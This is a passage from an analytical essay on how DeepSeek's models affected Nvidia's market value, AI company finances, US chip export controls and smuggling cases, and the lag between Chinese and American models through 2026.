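| 24 January 2025 | about $3.5 trillion | last close before the DeepSeek fall |
| 27 January 2025 | about $2.9 trillion | close on the day of the fall |
| 27 August 2026 | over $5.4 trillion | revenue and profit had more than doubled in a year |
| 6 October 2026 | nearly $6 trillion | record share price |
| 20 November 2026 | roughly $3 trillion | Huang had resigned on 12 November |
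| 23 November 2026 | about $4 trillion | the board reinstated Huang |
| 2 December 2026 | $3.66 trillion | close |
| 4 December 2026 | $3.30 trillion | during trading, down 9% on the day |

The August value comes from The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026), which also reports that Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year, while analysts had expected 45%. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) connects the sharp swings in November to Huang's departure over revelations about his personal relationships and his return eleven days later, so they had little to do with cheap AI.

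*英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a brief market notice in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reported without giving a cause that the shares traded at $136.81 on 4 December. That price was 16% above the close on the day of the DeepSeek crash but 4% below the price on the Friday before it, even though Nvidia's profits had tripled.

Investors were paying much less for each dollar of Nvidia's profit. Before the crash, the company was worth about 40 times its annual net income, estimated by multiplying the latest quarter by four. On 4 December 2026 it was worth less than 13 times. Some of the decline must reflect the turmoil around Huang, but in October, when the share price was at a record, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) already described the valuation as close to multi-year lows. A plausible explanation is that shareholders believe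 in the profits but doubt that they will last. Galloway said something similar about vaccines, whose value to shareholders he called "fleeting".

### The laboratories

Galloway's argument applies more directly to the companies that make models. He suggested in his essay that the market might have peaked with the news that SoftBank was close to leading a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. The deal valued OpenAI at about $300 billion, or 92 times its revenue by his calculation, compared with 2.3 times for TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

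Cheap open-weight models didn't stop customers from paying OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue reached about $13 billion in 2025, which made its earlier $300 billion valuation equal to 23 times revenue. By October 2025, investors were buying its shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Anthropic grew even faster, from about $1 billion in annual revenue at the start of 2025 to a rate of $14 billion a year in February 2026. It has since sold shares to the public, and they closed at a record on 2 December, according to 卢 (2026), in *英伟达市值一夜蒸发7900亿元*.

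Microsoft's accounts implied that OpenAI lost about $12 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Much of an AI company's spending goes on training its next model. That spending is hard to avoid, because if a company stopped and relied on its current model, a rival would soon offer a better one, or an equally good one for less.

Established technology companies were in a stronger position because their other businesses could pay for AI. Alphabet's net income rose from $100 billion in 2024 to $132 billion in 2025, despite its spending on data centers. But accounting rules spread the cost of a server over several years, so only a small part of what Alphabet spent on servers in 2025 was deducted from that year's profit. The rest will reduce its profits later, whether or not customers are still paying enough to cover it.

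## What did DeepSeek show about the race with China and the limits on chip exports?

In the first episode, Swisher noted that DeepSeek's app led Apple's chart of free apps. Daily Intelligencer's edited text quotes her calling this "China invading this country in a very different way". China came up again with Hoffman, in a joke about intellectual property theft, because OpenAI had just accused DeepSeek of training on its outputs. OpenAI got little sympathy because it had trained its own models on other people's work. Galloway later compared Sam Altman to Steve Jobs complaining that Bill Gates had stolen the graphical interface, which Apple had taken from Xerox.

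### "Xi or me"

Swisher then raised what she calls the "Xi or me" argument, that if the government slows down American technology companies, Xi Jinping's China will take the lead. She had been hearing it for years, including a version about social media from Mark Zuckerberg in a 2018 interview. Hoffman answered that DeepSeek proved the competition was real, and said he wanted AI to be "American intelligence". He also mentioned the usual objection, that companies bring up China to escape regulation.

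DeepSeek doesn't really answer that objection. It is good evidence that a Chinese company could get close to the best American models, which many people had doubted. But a company can face a real competitor and still use it as an excuse to avoid rules that would hardly slow it down. Hoffman needed evidence that regulation would make American companies lose their lead, and DeepSeek doesn't provide any. American companies faced almost no federal rules written for AI while DeepSeek, which had to comply with Chinese censorship, was catching up. President Biden's executive order mainly asked the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out.

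Hoffman's worry makes more sense for a rule that caused long delays. If the American lead is less than a year, delaying every new model by twelve months would erase it. Few proposals would have caused such delays. California's SB 1047, which much of the industry fought in 2024, would have required safety plans and testing for the most expensive models.

People also disagreed about how large a shock DeepSeek was. Trump called it a wake-up call, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Fortune reported. Galloway thought the better comparison was 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and Americans learned that they weren't "the only game in town". That seems closer to what happened, since R1 matched an American model that was already on sale. The newsletter International Intrigue pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on chips designed in the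 United States and made in Taiwan with Dutch machines.

Nobody in the second episode discussed whether releasing a capable model's weights might be dangerous. Anyone who downloads them can train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't take the model back. Others were already worried about this. In an interview with Schneider (2025) for *ChinaTalk*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said DeepSeek had done worse than any other model on Anthropic's test of willingness to give information on biological weapons, though he didn't think it was dangerous yet.

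The hosts did discuss the dangers of AI in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing with, by one host's count, 17 chief executives and three diplomats. According to StationLM's *Trump’s China Summit, Inflation Shock, and Silicon Valley’s Midterm Money* (2026), a machine transcript of the episode, they wanted the two governments to agree on standards and warnings for AI. One host suggested a modern equivalent of Interpol and noted that rival powers already cooperate on nuclear and biological weapons.

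### Which chips could DeepSeek legally buy?

The two episodes contain very little about export controls. Nobody argued about them in the second episode. Besides Swisher's line about fewer high-end chips, Deciphr AI's notes on the first episode record only a remark that open-source models had been "a boon for China" in keeping up. They include no discussion of the rules that had made the chips scarce.

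Galloway made the argument that week on his other podcast, *Prof G Markets*, where he described DeepSeek's methods as a "workaround" for the chips that the United States had withheld. In his February post, he wrote that the attempt to keep American chips out of China might prove a powerful argument for free trade. He said Nvidia could now tell the government that its restrictions had only given adversaries a reason to find workarounds. He didn't sound fully convinced, and ended the passage with "Anyways, it's an argument."

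He also wrote that DeepSeek didn't run on the Nvidia chips that the United States bans from sale to China, but by DeepSeek's own account it ran on one of them, the H800. The H800 was legal to sell to China when Nvidia introduced it, but had been banned for more than a year by the time V3 came out.

| Date | Change in US policy | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | license needed for chips above limits on both computing power and speed of data exchange | no A100 or H100; Nvidia introduces the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
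| October 2023 | limits on computing power alone, including power for a given chip area | no A800 or H800; Nvidia introduces the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | limits on advanced memory and more chipmaking tools | little direct effect, as the main target is Chinese chipmakers |
| April 2025 | license needed for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| July–August 2025 | government agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | sales can resume, but Beijing discourages them |
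| December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales to approved customers in return for 25% | Beijing limits purchases |

The 2022 rule had an obvious gap because it required a license only for chips that exceeded the limits on both computing power and data-exchange speed. Nvidia made the H800 by reducing the H100's data-exchange speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and leaving its computing power unchanged. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally for several months in 2023, until the government dropped the data-exchange test.

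DeepSeek reported using H800s for both V3 and R1. In material published with the *Nature* paper, it said it also owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work. Its parent, High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first export controls. All of this could have been legal, because the rules applied to new exports and a company in China could keep using chips it already had. DeepSeek has never published purchase records, so outsiders can't confirm when it got the H800s.

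### Wang's 50,000 chips

A few days before the crash, Alexandr Wang said on CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't talk about them because of export controls. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to American AI developers. He also called for more export controls, according to RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World*.

If Wang was right, DeepSeek had about a billion dollars' worth of banned chips. But he offered no evidence, and he seems to have mistaken Patel and colleagues' estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips for 50,000 H100s. They thought only about 10,000 were H100s and the rest were H800s and H20s. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews, and corrected it in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the essay he published that week.

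Even 10,000 H100s would be a problem, since Nvidia has never been free to sell that model to China. Amodei concluded that any DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled. But Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to the chips, which could include renting them in other countries, as Chinese companies could legally do. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the controls. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. Nvidia again disagreed, saying its own review had found only lawfully acquired H800s.

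In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than Hopper and which Nvidia isn't allowed to sell to China. Neither official published any evidence. I think DeepSeek has probably had some banned chips, but Wang's number is still unsupported, and V3 and R1 didn't need banned chips.

### Did the controls fail?

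Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the crash, took a view close to Galloway's, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress because engineers with limited computing power were learning to use it more efficiently. It added that the controls would cost American companies sales.

The chip shortage was partly why DeepSeek found more efficient ways to train its models. With H100s, its engineers would have had less reason to write special code for traffic between chips. But most of V3's savings came from dividing the model into experts, which saves computation on any chip. American companies also wanted cheaper training, even though they had no shortage.

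Amodei argued that greater efficiency makes the export controls more important. A company that finds a way to train the same model for half the money usually keeps spending the same amount and gets a better model. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies could use them too. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 20,000, and both learn to do four times as much with each chip. They would have the equivalent of 400,000 and 80,000 chips, so the American company would still have five times as much computing power.

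He also thought people were judging the controls too early. DeepSeek's success came from tens of thousands of chips, many of them bought before the ban or never covered by it. He didn't think the controls were designed to stop a purchase that small. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $10 billion would be hard and $100 billion harder still. If China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while.

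DeepSeek released R1 at an unusually good time to catch up. Companies had only just started using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought large gains. Amodei expected this opportunity to end once everyone was spending hundreds of millions or billions.

Amodei was defending export controls that stood to benefit his company, Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, agreed with him about the chip shortage. In 2024 Liang told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. According to International Intrigue, he told Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 that the controls were still a bottleneck. Liang might have exaggerated to get help from the government, but it would be odd for him to complain about controls that were helping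 him.

Amodei was more convincing about R1, because one good model trained on chips from 2023 couldn't show that export controls had failed. The better argument against the controls is a long-term one: they made the supply of Nvidia's chips unreliable, which gave China a strong reason to build its own. Efficient training methods would help it get by with worse chips in the meantime.

### From the H20 to the H200

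DeepSeek's success made the H20 look like a bigger gap in the export rules. The chip has about 15% of the H100's computing power, so it's poor for training. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can generate text. Generation speed matters most for reasoning models. Amodei wanted the government to ban H20 exports, and in April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for them.

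Three months later the administration changed its mind, after Huang persuaded Trump that Chinese developers would switch to Huawei if they couldn't buy from Nvidia. But Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in it. Nvidia denied there were any.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and agreed to sales of the H200 to China. The H200 has six to seven times the computing power of the H20, but he still withheld the Blackwell chips, which are better than both. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

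Swisher and Galloway discussed the decision four days later, in *Disney's OpenAI Investment, Nvidia Chip Deal, and Australia’s New Social Media Ban* (2025). Swisher read from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that compared the deal unfavorably with the sale of Manhattan. She thought the deal gave Nvidia what it wanted and the American public nothing. Galloway started out "mixed", because he still believed withholding chips had led to innovative workarounds. He would have liked to sell China just enough chips to discourage it from investing heavily in its own, while keeping the American lead. He compared this to cable companies paying program makers just enough to keep them from looking for another distributor.

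By the end he was as critical as Swisher. He worried about autonomous weapons, cyber warfare and military simulations, and he didn't trust the administration to decide which sales were safe. He said that if it was going to sell the chips anyway, it should at least have made China open its markets to more American products. He said the United States had helped a strategic competitor in exchange for a higher Nvidia share price.

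Galloway's and Huang's plans both depended on China wanting to buy. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Beijing had told technology companies to halt their H200 orders. Beijing later gave some buyers conditional approval, but sales didn't recover. In the May 2026 episode, one of the hosts said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 90% to zero, and in November Nvidia was still forecasting no data center computing revenue from China. Beijing was apparently willing to accept a shortage of good chips to give Chinese chipmakers customers, so more generous sales probably wouldn't have stopped it from supporting them.

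Chips kept reaching China illegally. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme involving $2.5 billion worth of servers, not all of which went to China. That is already more than the $1 billion Amodei thought smugglers could hide, but far less than the $100 billion he thought would be too much to hide.

Huang had long played down smuggling. He acknowledged it for the first time at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official has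 said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Senators of both parties were unimpressed and asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren saying that the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him. Two days before the hearing, House investigators had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. By the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

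### How far behind are Chinese models now?

In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older. He expected the gap in computing power between the US and China to grow with the next generation of chips. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't clearly grown or closed since then.

| Estimate | Who made it | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
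| January 2025, V3 | Amodei | 7–10 months |
| January 2026, average since 2023 | Epoch AI, a research group | 7 months |
| April 2026, DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 3–6 months |
| May 2026, DeepSeek-V4 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | about 8 months |

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are still some months behind the best American models. Estimates of the gap use different tests, and both DeepSeek and the American government have an interest in the answer. A constant lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability, because models improve more in eight months when progress is faster.

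It's hard to say how much of the lag comes from the controls. Chinese companies have smuggled chips, rented them abroad and learned from the outputs of American models, which would make the controls look less effective. They also have less money to spend, which could explain some of the lag. In May 2026 one of the hosts compared Alibaba's planned $53 billion for AI with the $650 billion that the large American companies were spending, and suggested that China could get more for its money. But Alibaba had announced the $53 billion as a three-year budget, and the American figure was for one year.

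Chinese developers now use both Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, but ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. V4 can run on either company's chips when it answers users. When DeepSeek released V4, it said that a shortage of computing power limited how many people it could serve with the larger version, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei delivered more chips. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, has trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware, so training without Nvidia is possible, at least for smaller models.

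By the end of 2025, Galloway was more worried about China's models than its chips. In *2026 Predictions*, Galloway (2025) forecast that China would flood the American market with cheap AI, as it had once done with steel, and bring down the share prices of large technology companies. He called this "AI dumping". He repeated the forecast in Pivot (2025), the podcast's annual predictions episode, and said the quickest way to build a big business was to offer "80% of the leader at 50% of the price".

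His evidence was that Airbnb and 80% of the start-ups backed by Andreessen Horowitz used open Chinese models. Airbnb does use one, but the 80% figure is a misunderstanding. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, was referring only to start-ups that used open models, which he put at 20% to 30% of the total. That would mean 16% to 24% of start-ups used open Chinese models.

Export controls do little to stop this kind of competition. An American company can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips in an American data center, so DeepSeek or Alibaba doesn't need any chips to serve that customer. But the comparison with steel works only if customers think the products are interchangeable. They are for many simple jobs, and Chinese models have put pressure on prices there. For harder work such as programming, businesses have kept paying for American models that are a few months ahead,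 and China hasn't caused the collapse Galloway predicted for 2026.
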